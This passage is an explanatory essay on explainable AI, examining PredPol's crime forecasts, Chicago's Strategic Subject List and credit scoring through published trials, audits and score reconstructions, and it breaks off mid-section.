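# Predictive Policing, Credit Scoring and Face Recognition as the Case for Explainable AI

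## What explainability means and why these three uses became its standard examples

Explainability is the degree to which people can find out, in terms they can use, how an automated system works or why it gave a particular output. Advocates of laws that would require it tend to use the same three examples: software that forecasts crime for the police, scoring systems that help decide who gets a loan, and programs that match a photograph of a face to a name. The people affected by these systems may all ask why, but they need different answers. A refused borrower wants to know which facts counted against the application and what would change the result. A person on a police list may first need to be told that the list exists. An explanation of how the software compared two faces is almost useless to a person arrested after a face match. How often the software picks out the wrong person and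 what other evidence the police had matter far more.

### What an organisation can disclose

Transparency is the broader term and covers the disclosure of any fact about a system, whether or not the recipients can understand it. In *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020) treat explainability as the part of transparency that makes raw information intelligible, though they acknowledge that other writers treat transparency as part of explainability. They add that data scientists prefer the term "interpretability", while most policy documents use "explainability". The Royal Society's policy briefing *Explainable AI* (2019) lists five terms in use (interpretable, explainable, transparent, justifiable and contestable) and warns that people use them inconsistently.

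The vocabulary is probably past saving. It is easier to ask what an organisation could actually hand over, and there are at least five things:

- The fact that it uses a system at all. Nobody can contest a score or a watch list they have never heard of.
- The data: what goes into the system, where it came from and whom it leaves out. The Royal Society counts this as part of explaining a system, and gives the example of city sensors that cover only certain kinds of neighbourhood.
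- Error rates, meaning how often the system is wrong and for which people. An outsider with access to the system can measure these by running it on cases with known answers, without any idea of how it works inside.
- The logic, which may be anything from a one-page overview to the full source code. Beaudouin and colleagues think source code worth demanding in a high-stakes lawsuit or an accident investigation, and of little value in many other situations.
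- The reasons for one decision, such as "too many recent applications for credit".

Researchers call an explanation of a system's whole logic global and an explanation of a single decision local. Developers often need a global explanation to see where a system will perform badly, while someone challenging a refused loan is usually better off with a local one. In the narrow sense, explainability covers only the system's logic and the reasons for its decisions. Transparency is broader and also covers the system's existence, its data and its error rates. An organisation can disclose some of these five things and withhold the others.

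### Ways of getting an answer

The simplest way to provide the logic or reasons behind a decision is to build an interpretable model, one that a person can follow directly. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) describes an Idaho county that assessed people awaiting trial with a questionnaire of eight equally weighted questions, so anyone could check the result by counting.

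Where the model is too complicated for that, its owner can offer a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces afterwards without simplifying the model. For example, a lender might rerun a refused application with a higher income to see whether the decision changes. Another approach is to fit a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complicated one's outputs, and explain that instead. The surrogate may match those outputs while relying on different features of the data, which would make the explanation plausible but wrong. The Royal Society also cites a 2018 study in which researchers found that the reasons Facebook gave users for showing them particular adverts were consistently misleading and left out key details.

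An audit tests a system's outputs or outcomes for error or unequal treatment, and it doesn't require an explanation of how the system works. For instance, Colorado's insurance regulator has discussed a test that infers customers' race from their names and addresses, then looks for racial gaps in the outputs of insurers' models.

Audits of this kind matter because models can use proxies, which are inputs that stand in for a characteristic the model never receives, as a postcode can stand in for ethnicity. In *Weapons of Math Destruction*, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil (2016) describes asking classes of data scientists whether a model of creditworthiness should include race. The students always answer that this would be unfair and probably illegal. When she then asks about zip codes, they find the idea acceptable at first, and take a little while to see that they would be building past injustices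 into the model. Proxies can also hide the role of race from someone reading an explanation of the model. An accurate explanation would list zip code as a reason but not race, so readers would need to know the area's racial makeup already to see the connection.

### Three sources of opacity

The reasons a person can't get an explanation also vary. In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell, then at the University of California, Berkeley, distinguished three sources of opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy, by a company protecting its product or a state protecting its methods. The second is lack of technical knowledge, since most of the people a program affects couldn't read its code even if it were published. The third is complexity, by which Burrell meant the mismatch between how machine learning operates on very large numbers of inputs and how people reason. Such a model may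 contain nothing that anyone, including the engineers who built it, would recognise as a reason.

The distinction is useful because each kind of opacity needs a different remedy. A court order can end secrecy and an expert witness can make up for a lack of technical knowledge, but neither does much about complexity, which leaves a choice between a simpler model and a post-hoc explanation of uncertain accuracy. For example, a short credit formula that a company guards as a trade secret is opaque only because it is secret and would be easy to follow once released, while a face recognition network would stay opaque even if its maker published every number in it.

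In practice the sources of opacity overlap, and complexity is a convenient excuse. O'Neil opens her book with the schools of Washington, D.C., which dismissed 206 teachers at the end of the 2010–11 school year for low evaluation scores. For many of them, the largest part of the score came from a statistical model of their pupils' test results. Teachers who asked for details were told that it was an algorithm and very complex. One of them, Sarah Bax, pressed an administrator for months and was promised a technical report. O'Neil describes the model as a guarded corporate secret, so the teachers faced all three of Burrell's obstacles, but the reply they got mentioned only complexity.

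Burrell's scheme is about opacity, so it does not cover failures with other causes. A police force that publishes an easily understood forecasting formula may still make bad forecasts if the records it uses reflect where officers happened to patrol.

### How the three uses came to be cited together

Computer scientists were already studying explanation in the 1970s, well before the field considered borrowers and suspects. They worked on "expert systems", collections of handwritten rules that had grown too complicated for users to follow. Beaudouin and colleagues date the revival of the research to 2016 and attribute it to the spread of neural networks with many layers, the European Union's new data protection regulation, and demand from industries that wanted to put AI into safety-critical machinery. Of these causes, only the regulation had much to do with the rights of people affected by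 AI systems.

Two widely read books drew attention to the people affected by opaque systems. One was *The Black Box Society*, by the law professor Frank Pasquale (2015). A black box can be a device that records everything, like the one in an aircraft, or a system whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose inner workings are not. Pasquale complained that companies and governments had become black boxes in both senses, collecting more and more about people while revealing less and less about what they did with it. His main subjects were reputation, search engines and finance, but he discussed credit scores and government watch lists on the same page. He distinguished "real" secrecy (a lock or a password), legal secrecy (a duty of confidence) and obfuscation, such as answering a request for information with 30 million pages of documents. Because all three are deliberate, he defined opacity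 as "remediable incomprehensibility".

His argument for openness concerns error as much as dignity, because faulty data and defective models "can't be corrected when they are hidden". But he did not think disclosure would be enough, since financiers had responded to earlier disclosure rules by making transactions more complicated. He concluded that a transaction too complex to explain to outsiders may be too complex to allow. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin later made a related case against black-box models in high-stakes decisions.

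O'Neil, who worked as a hedge fund analyst during the 2008 crash, covered all three uses in one book. She coined "weapons of math destruction" for models that combine opacity, scale and damage. Her examples include PredPol, a program that forecasts where crime will happen, and a Chicago police list that ranked about 400 people by how likely they were to be involved in a homicide. She also reports that San Diego police ran face recognition on 20,600 people between 2011 and 2015, sometimes using an iPad to photograph people they stopped.

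Credit is the exception in O'Neil's account, because she rather admires the original credit score. The FICO score, devised by the engineer Bill Fair and the mathematician Earl Isaac, draws on a borrower's debts and payment record. Lenders can see who goes on to default, so mistakes in the formula eventually show up. Borrowers also have a legal right to see and correct their credit reports. This right matters because the US Federal Trade Commission reported in 2013 that about 5 percent of consumers had an error serious enough to raise their borrowing costs. O'Neil calls these scores "relatively transparent". She objects instead to what she calls e-scores, unregulated ratings that companies assemble from browsing habits, purchases and location, and that the people they rate hardly ever see.

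Pasquale had used credit scores as a leading example of secrecy, arguing that a borrower whose bad score costs hundreds of thousands of dollars "will never understand exactly how it was calculated". He and O'Neil largely agree about the facts, but Pasquale wanted the scoring logic, while O'Neil was content with the data and some general advice on how to improve. Much of the later argument over whether credit scoring is explainable depends on which of these counts as an explanation.

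By the end of the decade, the examples were in common use. The Royal Society, citing Pasquale and Burrell, named police face recognition and the prediction of reoffending as sensitive uses of AI, and used a refused loan as its example of a decision someone might want to contest. Beaudouin and colleagues mention hidden discrimination in credit scoring and face recognition trained mostly on white faces within a few lines of each other. The examples were also used where they did not directly apply. When Colorado's insurance regulator introduced a 2021 law on unfair discrimination by insurers, it cited research on unequal error in face recognition.

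A set of citizens' juries, commissioned in 2018 by the UK's data protection regulator and a patient safety research centre, offers some evidence of why these uses became standard examples rather than the teacher scores or hiring tests that fill as many pages of O'Neil's book. Jurors weighed accuracy against having an explanation for four imagined systems, which diagnosed strokes, matched kidney donors, shortlisted job applicants and selected offenders for rehabilitation. They put accuracy first in the medical cases, but in criminal justice they placed a high value on an explanation because a person might need it to challenge the decision. This evidence is suggestive at best, since none of the scenarios was a loan, a crime forecast or a face match. Still, policing and lending fit the pattern because the decision does serious harm to a particular person, who has an obvious interest in fighting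 it.

### What lawmakers mean by the word

People who agree on the examples still disagree about what to require. A 2019 review found that 73 of 84 prominent AI strategy documents mentioned transparency or explainability. To learn what policymakers wanted when they used those words, O'Shaughnessy, writing at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, studied five laws, proposals and guidelines and interviewed people involved in them. The policymakers strongly favoured systems that people could understand, but many had only a limited awareness of "explanation" as machine-learning researchers use the word, to mean a family of techniques that account for a model's outputs.

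Of O'Shaughnessy's five cases, only the US rule on refused credit required anyone to give the affected person specific reasons for an individual decision. In 2011, US banking regulators issued guidance asking banks to have their models put to "effective challenge" by staff independent enough to be taken seriously. Explanation techniques suit that process well, as one imperfect test among several. A liability directive that the European Commission proposed in 2022 would have let courts order companies to disclose documentation and logs. Colorado required insurers to give its regulator an "explanation" of how they used outside consumer data, but this meant a general description. O'Shaughnessy doubted that an office overseeing hundreds of insurers had the resources to evaluate anything more technical.

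In the fifth case, Idaho passed a law in 2019 that opened to public inspection all the documents, data and records behind the tools that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. The law also stopped developers from withholding them as trade secrets, but it did not require explanations of how the tools worked. The original bill would also have banned any tool that was not "free from bias". Legislators removed that ban after a computer science professor told them that definitions of fairness conflict and another witness asked who would assess the tools and who would pay. The rest of the bill passed almost unanimously. In O'Shaughnessy's reading, disclosure let legislators agree on a remedy while they still disagreed about whether there was a problem.

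He concludes that explanation techniques are often too complex for regulators to evaluate, too uncertain to support a yes-or-no test of compliance, and too narrow to cover a whole system. The five cases were chosen for variety, so they cannot show how common these problems are, but they give good reason to doubt that a statute endorses the techniques just because it contains the word "explanation".

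During the Idaho debate, some lawmakers could not see how an eight-question form that never asked about race could be racially biased. The form's logic was plain, but reading the questions could not settle whether it treated people unequally, because that depended on its outcomes. The famous failures in policing, lending and face recognition need the same scrutiny before anyone counts them as arguments for explainable AI. The questions for each case are what the police force, lender or software company kept hidden, how the failure came to light, whether an explanation of the model would have shown it, and what legal or technical requirement followed.

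## PredPol's forecasts of where crime will happen

PredPol was a program that police departments used to decide which blocks to patrol. Researchers in California developed it with the Los Angeles police and released it in 2011. For each shift, it marked boxes on a map, each about the size of a city block, and the company advised officers to spend any free time during the shift inside them. Unlike Chicago's list, it made no forecasts about individual people. PredPol's founders published its one-line formula in academic journals, although critics often complain that such programs are opaque.

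### The formula

The founders borrowed the idea from seismology, where one earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks nearby. Crime can behave in a similar way, since burglars return to areas they know and one gang attack can provoke another. Mohler, Short and colleagues, in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, give the expected rate of crime in box n at time t as:

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

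The first term, μₙ, is a constant background rate for the box, which the program estimates from the past 365 days of crime reports. The sum runs over the earlier crimes in the box, which happened at times tᵢ. Each adds a boost that starts at θω and fades, faster if ω is large. The boost from one crime adds up to θ over all future days, so θ is the average number of follow-on crimes each crime sets off.

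Suppose, for illustration, that a box has a background rate of 0.01 crimes a day, that θ is 0.2 and that ω is 0.1. One crime yesterday adds 0.2 × 0.1 × e^(−0.1), or about 0.018, which raises the rate to about 0.028. The rate falls to about 0.02 after a week and about 0.011 after a month. A box with a background rate of 0.03 and no recent crime would rank higher throughout, so a year of frequent crime can count for more than a burglary last night.

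Crime records don't identify which crimes are aftershocks, so the program has to estimate that too. If a second crime happened in the example box today, the program would count it as 64 percent aftershock and 36 percent background, in proportion to the two parts of the rate. It splits every crime this way, re-estimates μ, θ and ω from the result, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change. Then it ranks the boxes and puts the top ones, usually twenty, on the map. The only inputs are the type, place and time of past crimes.

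### Trials in Los Angeles, Kent and Shreveport

Mohler and colleagues tested the formula in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013, and in two divisions of the police in Kent, England, in early 2013. Every day the program and a crime analyst each chose the same number of boxes. In Los Angeles a random draw then decided which map the officers got. The maps looked alike, and neither officers nor commanders knew there were two kinds. In Kent neither map went to officers, so patrols couldn't affect the result.

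In tests where officers hadn't seen the forecasts, the program predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts did. Its boxes contained 9.8 percent of the crimes in Maidstone, against 6.8 percent for the analyst's. The figures were 6.8 and 4.0 percent in Sevenoaks, and 4.7 and 2.1 percent in the Southwest division of Los Angeles. The boxes covered about 0.1 percent of the land in Kent and 1.3 percent in Southwest.

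The analysts were fairly weak competition, though. None of them did detectably better than a map that ranked boxes by the number of crimes in the past seven days, and in Southwest that map caught slightly more crime than the analyst (2.9 percent). The trial didn't include a map of the whole past year's crime, which is roughly what the background rate measures, so it can't show how much of the program's advantage came from the aftershock idea and how much from using a longer record of crime. The program's boxes hardly moved. In Southwest, 97 percent of them were in the same place the next day and 62 percent a month later, while the analyst kept only 27 percent from one day to the next. Mohler and colleagues cite earlier tests on historical data in which models of this kind beat standard hot-spot maps. But Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime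 reporting on predictive policing systems*, mention a field experiment in Pittsburgh in which a simple moving average of past crime captured more crime than the aftershock models did.

The trial's best-known result is a 7.4 percent reduction in crime, which is easy to misread. Mohler and colleagues obtained it by comparing each day's crime with the number of minutes officers spent in the boxes. On days with the program's map, every 1,000 minutes went with about one crime fewer. At average patrol levels that comes to 4.3 fewer crimes a week in each division, out of about 58 that they would expect with no patrols in the boxes at all. The reduction is therefore relative to no patrol, and not to the analysts' maps. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's guide to crime programs, rates PredPol's approach "Promising" but wrongly describes the 7.4 percent as an improvement on patrols that followed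 the analysts' maps. The analysts' maps had an estimated effect of 3.5 percent, which was not statistically significant. Two of the founders later conceded, in a paper with a third author, that the trial was too imprecise to show that the program reduced crime by more than the analysts did. That paper is Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*

Using patrol minutes is also a problem because the random draw decided which map officers got, but not how long they spent in the boxes. Officers went there in their spare time, and they probably have less of it on days with a lot of crime, so the same pattern could appear even if patrols deterred nobody. Crime was almost the same on days with the program's map as on days with the analyst's map, which is the comparison the draw did randomise. In the Foothill division, there were 346 crimes of the targeted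 types over 62 days with the program's map and 347 over 62 days with the analyst's. In North Hollywood, the averages were 8.7 and 8.9 a day. Daily crime counts vary so much that a real effect of a few percent could easily have gone unnoticed, but these counts are little evidence for one.

The authors also had a financial stake in the result, which they disclosed in the acknowledgments. Two of the seven, George Mohler and P. Jeffrey Brantingham, had founded PredPol, and three more sat on its advisory board. The other two worked for the police forces that took part. This doesn't invalidate a randomised trial, but it makes independent tests more valuable.

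RAND, a research organisation, independently evaluated a related idea in Shreveport, Louisiana. In 2012, three police districts there received maps from the department's own statistical model, which estimated the chance of a property crime in each 400-foot cell over the next month. Three control districts sent extra patrols to places where crimes had recently clustered. RAND found no statistical evidence that crime fell further in the districts with forecasts.

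The Shreveport experiment didn't use PredPol's formula, so its null result is only indirect evidence about that formula. The result is also weak, because a study of six districts could have missed a real effect. Commanders used the maps in different ways, and their effort fell by more than 60 percent over the experiment. In two of the districts, property crime dropped 35 percent relative to the controls in the first four months, when effort was high, but the gain didn't last. RAND also questioned more generally whether police need a predictive map when they could use an ordinary map of past crime.

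### Feedback between patrols and crime records

Officers record crimes where they patrol, so a program that learns from those records may send them back to the same streets, where they record more crimes. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions shape the data it later learns from.

In *To predict and serve?*, Kristian Lum and William Isaac (2016) tested PredPol's published formula on drug crime in Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without relying on police data, they applied a national health survey to a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents with the same demographic profile as the city. On this estimate, drug users lived all over Oakland, but police had recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere. Lum and Isaac fed the police records into the formula and noted which squares it would have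 flagged on each day of 2011. The formula would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the survey indicated similar drug use in both groups.

That disparity came from the records and didn't depend on feedback. To study feedback, Lum and Isaac reran the forecasts for the year and added 20 percent to the crimes in every flagged square, assuming that extra officers would find more. The forecasts then concentrated increasingly on the flagged squares. Because the 20 percent was an assumption, the simulation shows that a feedback loop can arise but not how strong it would be in a real city.

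Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explained the loop with a much simpler model. It has one officer, two areas (A and B), and an urn containing a ball for each recorded crime, coloured by area. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of that colour to the urn. Crimes in the other area go unrecorded that day.

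If the two areas have the same crime rate, the urn settles on a split that depends on the starting balls and on luck, and the records never show that the areas are equal. If the officer has a 10 percent chance of finding a crime in A and an 11 percent chance in B, every patrol eventually goes to B. Suppose the urn starts with equal numbers of balls for A and B. B then supplies 0.11/(0.10 + 0.11), or 52.4 percent, of the new balls, which is its correct share. But when B has 52.4 percent of the balls, it gets 52.4 percent of the patrols and supplies 54.8 percent of the next balls. B's share of the new balls is always a little higher than its share of the old ones, so its share keeps growing until it has all the patrols.

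With crime rates this close, the loop runs very slowly. By the same arithmetic, B's share would typically reach only two-thirds by the time A's tally had grown a thousandfold, and no police department keeps records on that scale. The loop runs faster when crime rates differ more and when old records drop out. Ensign and colleagues simulated 1,000 days with Oakland data, removing 1 percent of the balls each day. The busiest area should have received 56.7 percent of the patrols split between it and the second busiest, but it ended up with all of them.

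Reports from residents weaken the loop, because they arrive whether or not an officer is nearby. When Ensign and colleagues gave these reports half the weight, the split was closer to the correct one but still wrong. With reports alone, the loop disappears, provided that residents everywhere report crime at the same rate. Ensign and colleagues also proposed filtering the formula's inputs without changing the formula. If 90 percent of patrols go to A, the department would discard 90 percent of the crimes officers discover there. In simulations, this brought PredPol's forecasts back to roughly the right ratio. To use this method, a department has to know which crimes its officers discovered and where it sent those officers.

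In both models, police presence uncovers crime but never prevents it, even though PredPol's purpose was prevention. The urn model also has only two areas, and its officer chooses between them at random instead of following a ranked list.

PredPol replied that it used crimes that victims report, such as burglary and car theft, not arrests or drug offences. Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor who studies predictive policing, made a similar objection to the Oakland study and pointed out that Oakland didn't use the software. Lum responded in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data consisted of crime reports, including some that led to no arrest. The study looked at drug offences because a health survey provided an independent check on them, which most crimes lack.

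The company's reply has some merit, since a program that used only accurate victim reports would escape the loop, but departments did not always use PredPol that way. Police and other experts told The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, that the crime data fed to the program included incidents reported by officers as well as by the public. Four departments also used the program to predict drug crimes. The company said it advised customers against this but left the choice to them.

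Victim reports can be skewed as well. Akpinar and colleagues simulated crime in Bogotá, Colombia, using a survey in which the share of victims who went to the police ranged from 13 to 33 percent across districts. They fitted a model much like PredPol's to the reported crimes alone. In Usaquén, the district with the lowest reporting rate, the model flagged only a fifth of the correct number of hot spots, while in Kennedy, where more victims reported, it flagged 26 percent too many. A simple moving average made much the same errors, so using a formula that was even easier to understand would not have helped.

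Brantingham and colleagues looked for racial bias in the arrests from the Los Angeles trial. The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between days with the program's map and days with the analyst's. Officers made about twice as many arrests inside the program's boxes, but more crime happened there too, and arrests per crime were similar or lower. This is evidence that the program didn't make arrests more biased than the analysts did. It can't show that either kind of map was fair, and it leaves out stops and searches that ended without an arrest. Brantingham and colleagues thought pessimism might be warranted if a department used arrests or discretionary offences as data.

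### Millions of predictions on an unsecured server

For years outsiders could run the formula but couldn't see the predictions police received. Then in 2021, reporters from The Markup and the technology site Gizmodo followed a link on the Los Angeles police website to a storage folder that had no password and held PredPol's reports for dozens of departments. They discarded predictions from outside the dates when departments were using the software, which left 5.9 million predictions for 38 US jurisdictions between February 2018 and January 2021.

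They counted the predictions in each census block group, an area of roughly 600 to 3,000 people, and compared the most-targeted 5 percent of block groups with the jurisdiction as a whole. The most-targeted areas had a higher proportion of Black or Latino residents in at least 32 of the 38 jurisdictions, and a higher proportion of households earning under $45,000 a year in at least 27. In at least 28 jurisdictions, the least-targeted areas had a higher proportion of white residents.

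These counts of jurisdictions don't measure the size of the gaps, which were often modest. The median correlation between a block group's predictions and its population was −0.26 for white residents and 0.16 for Black residents. About ten jurisdictions didn't follow the pattern, in some cases because the program had flagged shopping-centre car parks in affluent areas.

The more serious limitation is that The Markup did not compare the predictions with local crime. PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, said that some areas received more boxes because their residents reported more crime, and the study can't rule that out. Federal surveys find that Black and Latino victims of violent crime are more likely than white victims to go to the police. Crime reports could therefore exaggerate the differences in crime between neighbourhoods even if every report is true.

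The founders already knew that the program could produce large disparities. In a 2018 paper they estimated that in Indianapolis it would have exposed Latino residents to two to four times as much patrol as white residents. They also found an adjustment that reduced the gap but made the forecasts somewhat less accurate. The company did not adopt it or send the paper to its police customers. MacDonald argued that the change would have reduced protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims. His position is defensible, but the people who stood to gain or lose from the change had no chance to debate it.

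It is also unclear how much the predictions changed policing. The Markup and Gizmodo filed more than 100 requests for police records, and most departments refused. In the 11 that supplied arrest data, arrests were more common in heavily targeted areas, but the rate was the same whether or not PredPol had predicted a crime there that day. Perhaps officers ignored the boxes. PredPol's software could log when officers entered a box and how long they stayed, which would have shown whether they did, but almost no department would release the logs. One Louisiana sheriff's office would not confirm that it used the program. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers said its members are not told when a forecast has contributed to a charge, and prosecutors polled by their own association had never heard of a forecast being used in a case.

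### Plainfield and the test against chance

The only department to release useful logs was in Plainfield, New Jersey. Its officials said they had paid for the software but rarely if ever used it to direct patrols. This made the city a good place to check accuracy, because a patrol can't have prevented a predicted crime where no officer turned up. In 2023 The Markup compared 23,631 unpatrolled predictions from February to December 2018 with the city's crime reports. Fewer than one in 200 matched a crime of the right type in the predicted box during the predicted shift.

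A low success rate means little until it is compared with that of randomly placed boxes, because crimes are rare and the predictions were numerous. The police recorded 139 robberies and aggravated assaults in the period, and PredPol made 5,722 unpatrolled predictions of these crimes. If each crime had matched exactly one prediction, only 2.4 percent of the predictions would have been correct.

Assuming Plainfield covers six square miles, a random box would have roughly a 0.05 percent chance of containing a robbery or assault in a given half-day, which is about the length of a police shift. The Markup used boxes 600 feet on a side, slightly larger than PredPol's own, to err in the program's favor. Each box covers about 1/465 of the city. The study's 297 days contain 594 half-days, with an average of about 0.23 robberies or assaults in each, and dividing 0.23 by 465 gives 0.05 percent.

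| | Robbery and aggravated assault | Burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 5,722 | 10,141 |
| Crimes on record | 139 | 116 |
| Crimes that matched a prediction | 20 | 8 |
| Correct predictions | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Expected from random boxes | 0.05% | 0.04% |

By this estimate, the program did about eleven times better than chance for robbery and assault, and about twice as well as chance for burglary. The Markup concluded that it was "slightly better than blindly throwing darts at a map", which is about right for burglary but too harsh for robbery and assault. But the counts are small, and the calculation treats crime as equally likely at every hour and on every piece of land, including parks and railway lines.

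Random boxes are too easy to beat, because nobody patrols a city at random. Crime clusters heavily. The Markup cites a Seattle study in which half of all reported incidents over 14 years occurred on 4.5 percent of the blocks. Anyone who put boxes on last year's worst corners would also do far better than chance. A fair test would compare PredPol's forecasts with a simple map of past crime, but The Markup didn't do this. Ana Lalley, the police chief of Elgin, Illinois, which had used the software and dropped it, wrote in a 2019 thesis that many officers believed they could make similar predictions from experience.

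### What was public and what was not

PredPol is a poor example of an unexplained model. Its formula was public, which helped its critics a great deal because Lum and Isaac could rebuild the program and run it on data from a city that had never bought it. Outsiders couldn't get the predictions, the patrol records or any independent measure of accuracy. The predictions were later exposed by a careless server setting. The patrol records and accuracy measure came from a single city, and only because its police had hardly used the software they bought.

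An explanation of the model would have added very little. For any box, it would have been something like "nine burglaries in the past year, the latest on Tuesday", which is accurate and easy to understand. Finding the racial pattern and the error rate required data for two audits: placing thousands of boxes on a census map and checking them against later crimes.

The consequences for PredPol were mostly lost business. The Los Angeles police dropped the program in 2020, citing their budget, after the department's inspector general could not determine whether it worked. By late 2021, only 15 of the 38 agencies in The Markup's study were still customers, and two of those had stopped using it. The European Union's later ban on some predictive policing applies to forecasts about people, not places.

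PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and planned to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which sells gunshot detectors and was formerly called ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers, arranged to buy some of its intellectual property and began moving its customers to a similar product. SoundThinking said it had not bought the source code of the prediction model. As of 2026, place-based prediction continues without PredPol, but its use has become harder to count. Ferguson predicted in 2021 that large vendors would build forecasts into their general police software and stop calling it predictive policing. Several companies that had promoted their products for that purpose were already avoiding the term, so a resident who wants to know whether a forecast guides local patrols may no longer have a product name to ask about.

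## Police predictions about people in Chicago and at the US Border Patrol

PredPol made forecasts about places. Between 2012 and 2019, the Chicago police also used forecasts about named people, through a program called the Strategic Subject List. It estimated each person's risk of becoming a "party to violence" within 18 months, that is, of shooting someone or being shot. A single score covered both, so an officer couldn't tell from a high score whether to expect an attacker or a victim.

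### The people on the list and the uses of their scores

The list that O'Neil wrote about had roughly 400 names. Later versions scored everyone the Chicago police had arrested in the previous four years, whatever the offence. By July 2018 that came to 399,412 people, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020). Someone arrested once for speeding could have a score, but a gunshot victim with no arrest record could not, because the police had no identification number for victims.

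Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology, led by the engineer Miles Wernick, built the model and calculated the scores, which ran from 0 to 500. Version 5, about which the most is known, had eight inputs:

- times the person had been the victim of a shooting
- times the person had been the victim of an aggravated battery or assault
- arrests for violent offences
- arrests for unlawful use of a weapon
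- arrests for drug offences
- age at the latest arrest (the younger, the higher the score)
- whether the person's involvement in crime was rising or falling
- gang affiliation

The police stressed that the scores did not use race, gender or neighbourhood. Most people on the list were still Black, because most people the Chicago police arrest are Black, and an arrest count partly reflects how heavily officers patrol the streets where someone lives. In 2017, Wernick told South Side Weekly, a local newspaper, that his tests showed the scores did not overstate or understate the risk for any race, but outsiders had no way to check this.

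The gentlest use of the scores was a program of home visits called Custom Notifications. Police officers, social workers and community leaders told people that they were at high risk and offered help such as job training or addiction treatment. The visits were also warnings. Under the department's directive, if police arrested someone after a visit, "the highest possible charges will be pursued". Jonathan Lewin, the deputy chief in charge of the list, said that any heavier penalty would result from the person's criminal record, not the score. His answer is incomplete, because the scores helped to decide who got a visit.

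Lewin also said that the department used the scores only for the visits and never to guide arrests. The Inspector General found other uses. District commanders could count a score as one of ten criteria for putting someone in a program for tougher prosecution of repeat offenders, and the list was part of the department's strategy against gangs. From March 2015, officers also cited scores in their arrest reports. Anyone on the force could look up a score, including officers whose work had nothing to do with these programs.

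Robert McDaniel, a young man from Chicago's West Side with only minor offences on his record, received one of the early visits in 2013. His visitors told him that he was likely to be involved in a shooting, but not whether he would shoot someone or be shot. He told the journalist Matt Stroud, for a 2021 article in The Verge, that neighbours who saw the police at his home took him for an informant, and that this was why people shot him on two later occasions.

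The motive given for the shootings comes from McDaniel himself. If he is right, the neighbours were reacting to the visit, so a fuller explanation of his score might not have protected him, but it would have given him something to dispute. The version in use at the time rated people mainly by their links to homicide victims, so his score may have reflected the people he knew more than anything he had done.

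### Rebuilding the scores by regression

For years the police refused to release the list or the method behind it. They called the algorithm proprietary, and Lewin said gangs might use it to identify vulnerable rivals. In February 2017 the Illinois attorney general's office ruled that the department had broken the state's freedom of information law by refusing the Chicago Sun-Times's request for the list. Three months later the police published scores and inputs for 398,684 people, without names. They still withheld the algorithm, and the Sun-Times and three independent journalists sued for it.

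The police may not have had the model they were guarding. The university had still not given it to them in August 2019, when they told the Inspector General that they planned to close the program.

The published data were enough for a reconstruction. For The New York Times' *Inside the Algorithm That Tries to Predict Gun Violence in Chicago* (2017), reporters worked backwards from the scores with a linear regression, which is about the simplest surrogate model there is. It treats the score as a sum:

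score ≈ b₀ + b₁ × (age in decades) + b₂ × (times shot) + b₃ × (weapons arrests) + …

A computer finds the values of b that bring this sum as close as possible to everyone's actual scores, measured by the total squared error. Each b estimates how many points the score changes when that input goes up by one and the others stay the same.

Among people with otherwise identical records, each additional decade of age lowered the score by about 40 points. Nobody over 30 reached 480. Having been the victim of a shooting or an assault raised the score far more than an arrest for weapons, drugs or domestic violence did. Gang affiliation, which applied to 16.3 percent of the people on the list, made almost no difference, and Wernick dropped it from the next version. The Times called its estimates approximate because some of the model's information was missing from the release, but they predicted the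 actual scores very accurately.

*How strategic is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List?* (Posadas, 2017), a separate reconstruction written for the research group Upturn, reached much the same result. It found that age accounted for about 89 percent of the variance in the scores, which means that guessing each score from age alone gives squared errors about 89 percent smaller than guessing the average score for everybody. An honest explanation to most people on the list would therefore have been that they were young when the police last arrested them. A counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have to be different for the result to change, would have been of little use to them, because the official input was age at the latest arrest, which does not change as a person grows older.

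The reconstructions also made it possible to check the police's public statements. A police spokesman had said that people came to the department's attention at a score of 250. Posadas counted 287,404 people above that score, or 72 percent of the list, so the threshold did little to single anyone out.

The police superintendent, Eddie Johnson, had said that about 1,400 people were "responsible for much of the violence". The Times found that the 1,400 people with the highest scores were involved in less than 20 percent of the city's gun violence in 2016. This contradicts a CBS report, based on police statements, that 1,500 people on the list were responsible for most of it. Still, 1,400 people are only 0.35 percent of the list, so the scores did identify people at unusual risk. More than a third of the people with the maximum score of 500 were involved in a shooting or murder that year.

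Even these figures probably overstate the model's accuracy, because the scores dated from the summer of 2016 and took account of shootings earlier that year. If a man was shot in April, the shooting would have raised his score by July and then counted as a successful prediction. The Times put the increase at around 20 points for someone who started at 460, and it thought the overall effect was small. A better test would use scores from a single date and count only later shootings.

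### A perfect score that the reconstruction couldn't explain

South Side Weekly looked for people whose scores didn't make sense given the published data. One was a teenager from North Lawndale with a score of 500. He had four drug arrests and had recently been the victim of an assault, but he had never been shot or arrested for violence or guns. He stood out among the 240 other people the newspaper found who were listed as gang-affiliated, had at least as many drug arrests and had recently been victims of an assault.

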